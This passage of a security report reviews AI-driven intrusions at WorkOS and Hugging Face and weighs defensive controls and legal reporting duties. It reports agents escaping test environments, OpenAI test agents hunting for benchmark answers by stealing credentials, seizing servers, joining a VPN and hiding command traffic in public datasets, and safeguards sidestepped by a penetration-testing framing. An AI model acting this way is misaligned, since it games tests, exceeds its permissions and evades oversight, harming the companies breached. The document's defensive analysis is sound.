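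ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator has to connect one. In the copies that researchers examined, attackers most often used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. According to the FBI, these models showed no observable safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing, in which a company pays for an authorised break-in.

Criminals and groups linked to China were using ARTEX within weeks. Sabin reports that one group aimed it at more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The FBI connects it to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. It also says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

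The FBI's alert originally said that a compromise of ConnectWise's backup customers "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further tenants. This widely repeated figure needs correcting, because the alert's later wording, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins".

Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and removed the code in October. But the tool had already spread, and in early November researchers could still find over 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

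### WorkOS: a sales tool with a guessable login

WorkOS's sales and customer staff used an internal tool to look up accounts. The tool combined records from the company's customer relationship management (CRM) software and its support and messaging systems. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger protections, but hadn't yet moved this one.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gives the dates:

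- **25 October:** an agent got into the tool's API, the first unauthorised access that WorkOS could confirm.
- **30 October:** the agent copied records in bulk. After it had finished, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the CRM system, and staff traced the queries to the tool. They closed it to the public and started replacing the credentials for the services connected to it.
- **2 November:** WorkOS announced the incident and began notifying customers.
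- **3 to 5 November:** a security researcher came forward and said the agent was theirs.

Once the agent had logged in to the tool, the tool fetched the CRM records for it, so the agent didn't need a password for the CRM system.

The records included names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with account histories and figures on how customers used WorkOS's products. They also included summaries and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers. A few support messages contained email addresses of the customers' own users. Cloudflare had found credentials in its stolen support cases, but WorkOS didn't list any among the exposed data. WorkOS found no sign that the agent had reached its login products.

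WorkOS named four gaps in the tool's protection.

| Gap | What was wrong | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Loose access settings left the API open to the internet | Find the API and send it requests |
| Weak credential | The API accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers | Log in |
| No rate limit | Nothing capped the number of requests | Copy records in bulk |
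| Poor monitoring | No alert led staff to the first access | Go unnoticed for five days |

WorkOS concludes that these controls would have prevented the incident or reduced the damage. Closing either of the first two gaps would probably have kept this agent out, while the other two mainly affected how much it could take. The employee noticed only the volume of queries, so an agent that copied the same records slowly might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

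#### How a test reached a real company

The researcher, whom WorkOS doesn't name, had been using ARTEX to run cybersecurity benchmarks when the agent escaped its test environment. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm found that the researcher's timestamps and request details matched WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence of who ran the agent. The researcher also says they deleted the data and shared it with nobody, but the logs can't confirm this.

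WorkOS doesn't explain why the agent picked its sales tool, but ARTEX can stray from its target. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes aiming it at the website of Joensen's own security company. ARTEX quickly began looking at other companies that merely resembled the target. Joensen then created a web address that led back to whichever machine was using it, and ARTEX began attacking itself. Even a careful tester with permission to attack one company could therefore end up attacking another.

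### Hugging Face: a hunt for test answers

In July, a group of agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and reached its internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents left their test environment and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and went looking for them.

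The agents used an application on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base. A Modal customer had built it to run code that visitors submitted and had put it online without a login. An agent exploited the application to take control of the customer's container. Modal stresses that its platform was not compromised and that no other customer was affected. Its technology chief, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), attributes the break-in to a flaw in the customer's code. According to OpenAI (2026), its models accessed four accounts on four outside services during the incident, using credentials that anyone could have found online.

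#### From a dataset to the internal network

OpenAI's later technical report and Hugging Face's own disclosures describe the path in broadly the same way:

1. **Users' credentials.** On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could upload files, then shared the credentials with other agents.
2. **A dataset that exposed secrets.** Hugging Face has servers, called workers, that open datasets to process them. On 11 July an agent published a dataset that made a worker return its own environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's live systems.
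3. **Commands on the workers.** Through a second flaw, agents ran their own commands on a worker. They eventually did this on 41 workers.
4. **Clusters.** The agents took full control of a machine that ran a worker and read a credential for the software that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.
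5. **The internal network.** They collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories, the staff messaging system and the company VPN. With the VPN credentials, they connected the application on Modal to Hugging Face's private network.
6. **Source code.** They downloaded four private repositories. They also changed one and proposed the change for review, but nobody merged or released it.

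The fifth step got the agents past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's code. Okta had blocked the use of a stolen Drift token by refusing connections from unknown addresses, but this defense protects less once an intruder can join the trusted network.

The agents also hid their instructions in ordinary traffic. According to OpenAI, a script on the workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. This traffic would have looked like Hugging Face's servers using the company's own service.

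#### What they read

The agents read far less data than they probably could have reached. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. The only customer records they read were technical details about search queries.

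But the agents put some of what they read in public datasets. OpenAI reports that one agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI doesn't mention encryption in that case. The agents seem to have used public datasets simply as convenient storage.

#### How Hugging Face noticed

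Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses language models to sort serious alerts from routine ones. The agents had moved between its clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response had been too slow.

To understand the attack, Hugging Face's staff first gave the logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

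Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff didn't investigate their own agents until after a separate alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which by then had contained the intrusion and replaced two of those credentials.

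The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including preparations elsewhere. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

### Old flaws found faster, or rare flaws made cheap to find?

Some security experts think agents only speed up familiar attacks. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian say that ARTEX exploits the same kinds of flaws human hackers have used for years. If so, companies mainly need to apply the basic controls they already know.

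The WorkOS case involved a very basic security mistake, a predictable password on a public API. Parts of the Hugging Face case also involved basic mistakes. A login page on the Modal application would have made it a much less convenient base for the attack, and nobody should have left 14 working credentials in a public dataset.

The intrusion into Hugging Face is harder to explain this way. OpenAI says its models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, and Hugging Face could not have patched a flaw that nobody had reported. But it could have limited what a worker could reach. Wiz's earlier research on Hugging Face had shown how much an attacker could gain by getting the company's machines to load a malicious file.

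Such limits did stop one agent, which was running on GPT-5.6 Sol. It broke into a worker and got credentials for the machine, but the cluster refused its requests for other secrets. Agents running on OpenAI's stronger research model found other routes and got much further from the same kind of worker. A control that stops most intruders is less reassuring when many agents can keep looking for a way around it.

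Agents also change which flaws a company can afford to leave alone. If a proportion p of internal tools accept a guessable credential, an attacker who tries n tools finds at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one tool in 500 has this flaw. A person who tries 50 tools has about a 10% chance of finding one with the flaw, while a group of agents that tries 5,000 is almost certain to find one. Few people would bother to try that many obscure tools by hand.

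This applies to WorkOS as well. Leaving an obscure sales tool until last in a long migration was reasonable when few attackers were likely to find it. The FBI now lists sales-support systems among the neglected places where ARTEX does particularly well. The case is weaker evidence because WorkOS has not published how long the API was open before 25 October. If it had been open for years, the agent may have found something that human attackers had missed, whereas a week would show only that the agent was quick.

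The Hugging Face case may exaggerate what ordinary criminals can do, since most of it was the work of an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Criminals using ARTEX mostly run cheaper models. But Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that open models were getting close to the leading ones in ability, so criminals may soon have something similar.

On balance, the cases support the view that companies can no longer safely leave minor flaws unfixed. Meyers and Valadon are right that the flaws are familiar, and most of the repairs are too. But companies have always had more flaws than time to fix them, and have relied on attackers not finding the minor ones. In its December notice, the FBI warned that agents rapidly chain minor misconfigurations together, and advised companies to first fix flaws that lie on a path to important systems, even if a standard severity list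 ranks them low.

One weakness of agents is that they generate a lot of conspicuous activity. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that this could make them easier to detect, but that a thief may only need to finish before anyone responds. At WorkOS, this activity exposed the agent after it had copied the records.

### When nobody meant to attack

WorkOS calls the agent's contact with its systems "unintended", and OpenAI uses the same word for its models' actions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No public evidence shows that either operator wanted the intrusion. Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, compares the Hugging Face case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after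 an experiment got out of control.

OpenAI's agents stole credentials, took over servers and concealed what they copied because this helped them get the test answers. Their lack of a malicious motive did little to limit what they did. A criminal after customer data could have taken much the same steps.

It makes more sense to decide what to protect by starting with what any intruder could reach. Companies often start by asking who would want to attack a system instead. By that standard, WorkOS's sales tool would have been a low priority, and few people at Hugging Face would have thought of a model trying to cheat on a test as a possible attacker.

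The victims could not tell the intruder's motive from their logs either. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), described an AI-assisted attack tool and linked to reports about hacking groups. Hugging Face went to law enforcement. Both responses were sensible, since an intruder had taken the companies' data and they could not know what would happen to it. The motive mattered more afterwards, because it affected the risk to customers. WorkOS had warned them that criminals might use details from the stolen conversations to make fraudulent requests look genuine. That risk is much lower if the researcher really did delete the conversations.

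## Which controls would have stopped each attack

Most of these attacks worked because a server accepted a valid credential from the wrong caller. Seven controls, all older than chatbots, make that less likely or less damaging: narrow scopes, short-lived credentials, restriction to known networks, removal of secrets from logs and traces, separation of tenants, rate limits, and alerts on unusual use of valid credentials.

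### What the controls do to one request

Suppose a thief copies the key that the furniture shop's chatbot uses for the document store and sends a request with it from a laptop at home.

If the key is short-lived, the store refuses any request made with it after it expires. The shop's software then has to keep fetching new keys, and the chatbot fails if the service that issues them fails. Some older programs accept only permanent keys, so the shop might have to replace those programs. Expiry helps most after a mass theft. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that some files from the systems hit in March contained active database passwords. Willing (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* that such credentials can leave a company exposed long after the malicious packages are gone.

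If the key works only from known networks, the store also checks the sender's address and rejects requests from the laptop. Salesforce blocked an attempt to reach Okta's data with a stolen Drift token this way. The main drawback is having to keep the list of allowed addresses up to date.

Next, the store checks the key's scope, so a key for searching manuals can't delete them. Finding the narrowest scope that works takes an engineer's time, and a scope that is too narrow may break a feature months later, when a program first needs a permission that nobody remembered. Uber seems to have limited its credentials well, since the stolen ones opened none of its other systems, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026).

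Separating tenants means the store searches for the manual only in the shop's own share. A software check is cheap, but one bug can defeat it. Separate machines are safer but cost more because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, hosts save money by processing several customers' requests together.

A rate limit blocks the key's requests above a set number. The thief gets fewer manuals, but an engineer with a good reason to copy the whole store also has to wait.

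The other two controls don't block the request. One removes secrets from stored text, so the thief gets the troubleshooting guide without the administrator's password. Software can remove secrets as it writes a record or by scanning records later, but scanning later leaves secrets in storage until the scan runs. Removing too much makes traces less useful for training.

Alerting compares a request with how the key is normally used. It takes staff time, much of it spent on false alarms, and helps only if somebody responds quickly. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* reports that Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage that held the driver's licences, and no alert fired.

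Adding controls during an emergency is more disruptive than adding them beforehand. Cursor temporarily switched off services "well beyond what the evidence required", interrupting some of its features. Notion disabled Insights while it investigated (Notion, *Fireworks AI incident*, 2026), and Fireworks suspended some dataset uploads and downloads. David advises companies to practise cutting off a supplier, which would also show them what breaks.

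### The controls against the cases

In the tables below, "stopped" means the attacker would have got nothing of value, and "limited" means the attacker would have got less data, reached fewer systems or had less time. The marks are judgements based on the public accounts, on the assumption that the attacker would have made the same moves and not looked for a way around the control.

| Case | Narrow scopes | Short-lived credentials | Known networks only |
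|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Limited: the first key was already read-only, but a later one could write | Limited: keys in old traces would have expired | Stopped, if the thief worked from outside Fireworks |
| Uber | Limited, and did: the credentials opened no other Uber system | Limited: a copied key would soon have expired | Stopped, on the same condition |
| Drift's customers | Limited: a sales chatbot probably needs few support cases | No effect: the thief could probably renew tokens | Stopped, as at Okta |
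| LiteLLM, October | Stopped: the agents' token only had to propose changes | Stopped: the key leaked in May would have expired | Stopped: an internal tool can refuse outside addresses |
| Vertex AI | Stopped: each model's account could have read only that model | No effect: the attacker's code could request new tokens | Limited: copied tokens would fail elsewhere, but still work inside |
| Replicate | Stopped: the director's login could have covered one customer | No effect: the connection was already logged in | No effect: the commands came from Replicate's own network |
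| Distillation | No effect: the key exists to ask questions | Limited: stolen keys would expire, but fake accounts would not | Limited: this blocks stolen keys, but not fake accounts |
| Lilli | Limited: the application's account could have lacked the right to edit prompts | No effect: the endpoint needed no credential | Stopped: only staff could have reached the API |
| WorkOS | Limited: the tool could have fetched fewer records | No effect: the agent could have guessed a new credential too | Stopped: the agent could not have reached the tool |
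| Hugging Face | Limited: this held back one agent, but not the stronger ones | Limited: fewer of the credentials would have worked | Limited: the agents joined the company's VPN |

| Case | Secrets removed from stored text | Separate tenants | Rate limits | Alerts on valid credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Limited: the traces would have leaked, but opened nothing else | Limited: each internal credential at Fireworks would have exposed fewer customers | No effect: training requires reading the data in bulk | Limited, and did: monitoring found the intruder, but late |
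| Uber | No effect: the thief took licences, not keys | Limited, as for Cursor | Limited: fewer licences copied before Uber cut access | Limited: Uber could have cut access sooner |
| Drift's customers | Limited: support cases would have leaked without working keys | Limited: Drift could have stored customers' tokens separately | Limited: the bulk copy at Cloudflare took about three minutes | Limited: the thief entered Cloudflare's account days before the bulk copy |
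| LiteLLM, October | Stopped: a scan could have caught the key before publication | No effect: the attack crossed no customer boundary | No effect: a release takes few requests | Limited: 11 days passed between entry and release |
| Vertex AI | No effect: the tokens came from the running system | No effect: all the models belonged to one customer | Limited: a cap on outgoing data slows the theft of large models | Limited: a model that lists its neighbours looks odd |
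| Replicate | No effect: the attack used no stored secret | Stopped: there would have been no shared queue | No effect: altering an answer takes few commands | Limited: only odd commands would stand out |
| Distillation | No effect: fake accounts need no stolen secrets | No effect: the answers go to whoever asked | Limited: the distiller needs more accounts | Limited: new accounts replace banned ones |
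| Lilli | No effect: the way in was a flaw in the API | No effect: Lilli served one company | Limited: bulk copying would take longer | No effect: there was no credential to watch |
| WorkOS | No effect: WorkOS listed no credentials among the exposed data | No effect: staff needed to see every customer | Limited: bulk copying would take longer | Limited: the first access came five days before the bulk copy |
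| Hugging Face | Limited: the agents would have lost their 14 starting credentials | Limited: workers that open strangers' files could run apart from internal systems | Limited: the agents took thousands of actions a day | Limited, and did: but the agents moved over a weekend |

Vercel is missing because neither it nor Context.ai has explained how the attacker got from a token to the employee's account.

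Restricting access to known networks would have stopped six of the ten attacks, more than any other control. That count probably overstates its value, because the intruder at Fireworks, like the one at Drift, might have switched to the supplier's own machines if the restriction had been in place. Still, the restriction is fairly easy to apply when the supplier has fixed addresses.

Short-lived credentials, a standard recommendation, would have stopped only one attack outright, partly because several of the attackers could have obtained new ones. Rate limits and alerts would not have stopped any attack in the tables, but they would have limited most of them. They work even when the company doesn't know which credential an attacker holds.

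The October attack on LiteLLM was the easiest to prevent. Any of four controls would have stopped it, as would cancelling the leaked key.

### Counting what one key can reach

Cursor's chain makes a simple credential graph:

vendor key → trace store → internal systems → marketplace cache → users' machines

An attacker with the key can reach four systems. If the traces contained no live credentials, the attacker could not get from the trace store to the internal systems, and could reach only one. Other changes would block the attack at different steps.

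| Change | What the thief can still reach | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trace store, internal systems, marketplace cache, users' machines | 4 |
| The editor rejects altered extensions | Trace store, internal systems, marketplace cache | 3 |
| No live credentials in the internal data | Trace store, internal systems | 2 |
| No live credentials in the traces | Trace store | 1 |
| The key works only from Fireworks' network | Nothing, unless the thief is on that network | 0 |

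The count is crude because it treats up to 5,000 users' machines as one system, and a count of one still means that some users' traces leak.

It also assumes that the removal is perfect. Cursor had removed credentials from the traces but missed a few. If the traces had contained 1,000 credentials and the software had caught 99.9% of them, one would have remained, and if that one still worked, the count would have gone back to four. Expiry is a useful second control because it also disables credentials that the software misses.

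### Why multiplying the odds misleads

A company might estimate the risk of a chain like this by multiplying the chances of success at each hop. If a thief has a 27% chance of finding a working key in the traces and a 27% chance of finding another in the internal data, the chance of finding both appears to be about 7%.

That is correct only if success at one hop doesn't make success at the next more likely. At Cursor the same weakness occurred twice. The traces contained live credentials, and the data those credentials gave access to contained more of them.

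Suppose that three companies in ten leave working keys in stored text. At those companies a thief who searches a store finds a key nine times out of ten, and at the other seven never. Across all ten, the chance at each hop is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, as before. But the chance of succeeding at both hops is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 24%,

more than three times the first estimate. With four such hops, multiplying gives about 0.5%, while the true figure is about 20%. The multiplication works only if each later figure is the chance of success given that the thief has already got that far. Here that is 90%, not 27%.

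These numbers are invented, but other cases follow the same pattern. At LiteLLM, one stored secret led to others, and the same probably happened at Drift.

Two controls of the same kind protect less than they seem to, since a scanner that misses homemade passwords in traces will miss them in support messages too. Adding an address restriction helps more because it fails for different reasons. But a company can block several hops at once by no longer leaving keys in stored text.

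### Does AI need new defences?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks companies mainly need to follow familiar security practices properly, as it set out in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, and that none of the weaknesses is new. The NCSC thinks AI agents have changed the speed of discovery, since they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. It also considers today's agents noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be.

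A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) sounded more urgent. It followed a test in which two models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, which had no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up the advice, which was still conventional, as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Installing updates that quickly can be risky, since the companies that installed LiteLLM's poisoned releases within hours were the ones that got the malware. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes quickly and wait a few days before installing other updates.

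The cases mostly support the NCSC. Ordinary controls would have stopped or limited every break-in in the tables. McKinsey had an old kind of database flaw, WorkOS had a guessable login, and LiteLLM had a key that nobody had cancelled. The Context.ai break-in began when an employee downloaded cheats for a game, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover*.

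It is easy to name a missing control after a breach. Cursor had a read-only key, software that removed credentials, and monitoring that worked. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process only months earlier. Best practice would prevent nearly every attack only if companies followed it without lapses, which few manage. Patching would not have closed the flaws at Hugging Face, because they had not been reported.

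The NCSC was also discussing attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI systems. People who want AI-specific defences point to agents with wide permissions, secrets in prompts and traces, and monitoring that misses what happens inside the application. Narrow scopes, a long-established control, are the best available remedy for the new problem of agent permissions. Traces from coding agents are similarly a new place for keys to accumulate, but ordinary scanning and expiry deal with most of them.

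Distillation is the clearest exception, because the distiller's requests are within the account's scope. The replaced model at Prime Intellect is a partial exception, because only the host can check the model's files, while a customer can only test the answers. Zhou and colleagues call the property at stake service integrity. It requires the answers to stay within a small tolerance of those from the model the customer is paying for, and the bill to match the published prices.

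#### Monitoring the application as a whole

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that companies should expect attacks on LLM applications and watch for them continuously, much as security teams already do with office computers. It divides the threats into 14 categories, including prompt injection, tampering with a model in use and copying a model through its API, and matches attack methods to things worth recording.

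The application would record which retrieved passages it used, where each came from and a fingerprint of its text. Staff could then spot a passage that changed unexpectedly or kept appearing in answers to unrelated questions. When another program sends a reply, software would check whether a field that should contain "true" or "false" contains an instruction instead. It would also record where the reply sits in the prompt, since models tend to give more weight to text near the end.

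These records would reveal an edit to the documents behind an assistant like Lilli. They would not have helped Uber, where no model took part in the theft. Zhang and colleagues exclude conventional software flaws from their scope, so a company that bought only this kind of monitoring would miss how most of these attackers got in.

It is harder to say how much a company loses without it. The public cases include only attacks that somebody noticed, and altered answers are easy to miss. The NCSC's "nearly everything it has seen" has the same limitation. Research offers limited help, because researchers test defences on real services at less than half the rate of attacks, according to Zhou and colleagues.

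The proposal also creates a risk, because some of its checks need the full text of prompts, and users paste keys into prompts. A company that records everything for security builds another store of keys like Cursor's traces. It can reduce the risk by keeping only fingerprints where they are enough, removing secrets from the rest before storing it, and deleting the text after a few weeks.

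## Legal duties, costs and responsibility after a breach

A stolen key creates legal duties when someone uses it to reach legally protected data. The breached organization then has to work out what the intruder read, whom the data describes and which authorities to tell. If a supplier lost the data, the company that collected it usually still has to report the breach and may have to pay most of the costs.

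### How long the notices took

Fireworks AI discovered the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026. Uber's notices to state attorneys general are dated 10 November, five weeks later. The table draws on the timeline David compiled, Notion's advisory and the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

| Who told whom | Start of the wait | Notice | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks told Uber | 6 October, when Fireworks found the misuse | 9 October | 3 |
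| Uber told the states | 9 October, when Uber heard from Fireworks | 10 November | 32 |
| Fireworks told Notion that customer data might be involved | 24 October, the second intrusion | 6 November | 13 |
| Notion told affected customers | 6 November, when Notion heard this | 9 November | 3 |
| Fireworks announced the second intrusion to its customers | 24 October | 9 November | 16 |

If the first intrusion exposed Notion's transcripts, Notion waited 31 days, not 13.

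The three days before Fireworks told Uber may have mattered most. The intruder read the driver's licence data on 7 October, and Uber cut its connections on the day it heard, so a warning on 6 October might have prevented the theft. But Fireworks may not have known that day which customers' keys the intruder had.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a theft of data from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later, on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

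Early notices are often wrong. OpenAI corrected its notice in December to add some ChatGPT users, and Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence of access to datasets. Hugging Face announced its July intrusion the same week it detected it, while still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. An incomplete warning is still useful because the recipient can cancel keys immediately and read the details later.

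### Why the customer answers for its supplier

Bot Mutiny reports that Michal Komorski, the driver suing Fireworks, uploaded his licence to Uber to prove his identity. He had no say in where Uber stored it or which suppliers could read it. If Uber could pass its legal duties to a supplier along with the data, drivers would have to pursue companies they had never heard of.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller reports the breach to the regulator and, if it puts people at high risk, tells them too. US state laws divide these duties in a similar way between the company that owns the data and any company that stores it for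 the owner.

With AI services, the chain can be longer. When a business uses Notion's AI, the business is normally the controller, Notion is its processor and Fireworks is Notion's processor. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, points out that Notion's customers must therefore assess the breach themselves if the chats contain personal data. They have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator. A German firm that read Notion's email at noon on Monday 9 November had until noon on Thursday, although it had probably never dealt with Fireworks.

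Notion gave workspace owners a list of affected members and the number of exposed items for each. The stolen transcripts carried no names for most workspaces, so Notion presumably matched them with its own records, which a thief who has only the transcripts can't do. Owners who had proved control of their company's web domain could also download the exposed content, including a version that marks possible credentials. Cornelißen cites commenters on Hacker News who said that Notion did not automatically notify individual members, which left that to the owners.

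#### Uber's earlier breaches

Uber has previously settled with regulators over a breach of data held on another company's systems. In 2014 an intruder accessed consumer and driver data that Uber kept with an outside cloud provider. According to the law firm Orrick (2017), Uber settled with the New York attorney general in January 2016 over its slow disclosure of that breach. It then settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2017, before revealing that it had suffered another breach in 2016.

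Uber notified the people affected by the 2016 breach a year late. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, according to the law firm Hunton, and promised to protect user data on third-party platforms. The Alaska Department of Law announced that the state would give $100 to each driver there whose licence number the hackers had accessed.

Lilly reports that 149,346 people were affected in 2026. Paying each of them $100 would come to about $14.9 million. A similar settlement is far from certain, because the states in the earlier case were mainly punishing Uber for not disclosing the breach for a year, whereas in 2026 it reported the theft in about a month. But if Uber's promise about third-party platforms is still binding, regulators have an obvious reason to ask whether the storage that Fireworks could read complied with it.

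### The main rules and their deadlines

The rules below come from the EU and the United States. NIS2 is the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. Each member state puts the directive into its own law. SB 53 is California's law on the most powerful AI models, in force since January 2026. The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted its disclosure rule in 2023.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Deadline |
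|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers of personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
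| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants | None, since this is a standing duty to make the system secure | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, in addition to a standing duty to secure the model | Without undue delay |
| US state breach laws | Companies that own residents' personal data | Access to listed kinds of data, such as a name with a driver's licence number | Varies, and is 30 days in California |
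| SEC disclosure rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A supplier should therefore check the dates in the current text of the Act. The Commission also proposed giving controllers 96 hours to report a breach under the GDPR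 and requiring reports only when the risk to people is high. Cornelißen still gave the limit as 72 hours in November 2026.

Several of these deadlines depend on the company's own judgement. A listed company must disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the SEC requires it to make that decision without unreasonable delay. The theft of 149,346 licence records may well not be material to investors in a company as large as Uber, though it matters a great deal to the drivers.

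The laws on security are even less exact. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", and many American laws require "reasonable security". The law firm Baker McKenzie applies the American standard to APIs and recommends access controls, identity management, real-time monitoring and written records that a company can use to defend itself. After a breach, a regulator decides whether the company did enough. WorkOS would find it hard to defend its guessable login. Hugging Face has a better case, because some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used were previously unknown.

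#### When Uber's 30 days began

Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach or hearing of it from someone else. Uber's notice, as described by Reuters in the Deccan Chronicle, includes two dates from which such a period could possibly be counted. On 9 October, the provider told Uber that someone had used compromised credentials to enter Uber's account with it. On 13 October, the investigation established that the intruder had accessed Uber's data, including personal information.

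The thirty-day deadline is 8 November if counted from the first date and 12 November if counted from the second. Uber dated its notice 10 November, so whether it was late depends on which date applies. California allows extra time to determine the scope of a breach, which should help Uber. A company that wants to avoid this dispute can count the thirty days from the first warning.

Florida requires companies to report breaches to its attorney general within 30 days. Pam Bondi, the attorney general at the time, called Uber's year-long delay in reporting its 2016 breach "inexcusable" (Insurance Journal, 2017). A company with drivers in many states, like Uber, usually has to plan around the shortest state limit.

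### Stolen weights and altered answers

Most reporting duties were written to protect people whose data has leaked, not for cases where an attacker copies a model or changes its responses to users.

| Rule | Stolen weights | Altered prompt or model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Covered only if someone could recover personal data from the weights | Covered only if the attacker also reads, changes or destroys personal data |
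| NIS2 | Covered if the incident is serious enough | Covered on the same condition |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The supplier must guard against attacks on confidentiality | The supplier must make the system resist unauthorised changes to its outputs |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The supplier must protect the model | Covers the supplier's own model, but not a customer's system prompt |
| US state breach laws | Almost never covered | Almost never covered |
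| SEC disclosure rule | Covered if material | Covered if material |
| SB 53 | Reportable if the theft leads to death or injury | Reportable if a change to the weights leads to death or injury |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but the theft of those weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Copying a leading model and quietly selling it would not qualify on its own. By the time anyone could link an injury to the theft, a report within 15 days would be too late to help contain the stolen copy.

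The EU goes further in two places. Its voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Under the detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if it could lead to the theft of the provider's own trade secrets, so a host whose own secret model was stolen would probably have to report it within 24 hours. If a customer's model was stolen, the host would have to report it only if the incident met one of the other tests, such as the damage done to the customer.

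At McKinsey, CodeWall's agent read some employees' search histories. These are personal data, so the GDPR would protect European staff. If an intruder had only changed the discount rate in Lilli's system prompt, no personal data would have been touched, and McKinsey might have had no legal duty to tell anyone. Its clients would have had to rely on their contracts. For 53 hours, Prime Intellect's customers could receive answers from a model that no longer refused harmful requests. Privacy law would not have required the company to warn them, but it published a detailed notice.

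This gap is hard to close. Companies edit prompts and replace models all the time, and a law that required them to report every unexpected change would produce thousands of useless reports. A workable rule might cover changes made by an unauthorised person to a system whose advice affects health, money or legal rights. Article 15 covers some of those systems but sets no deadline for reporting an attack. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems applies only where there is serious harm.

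### What a breach costs

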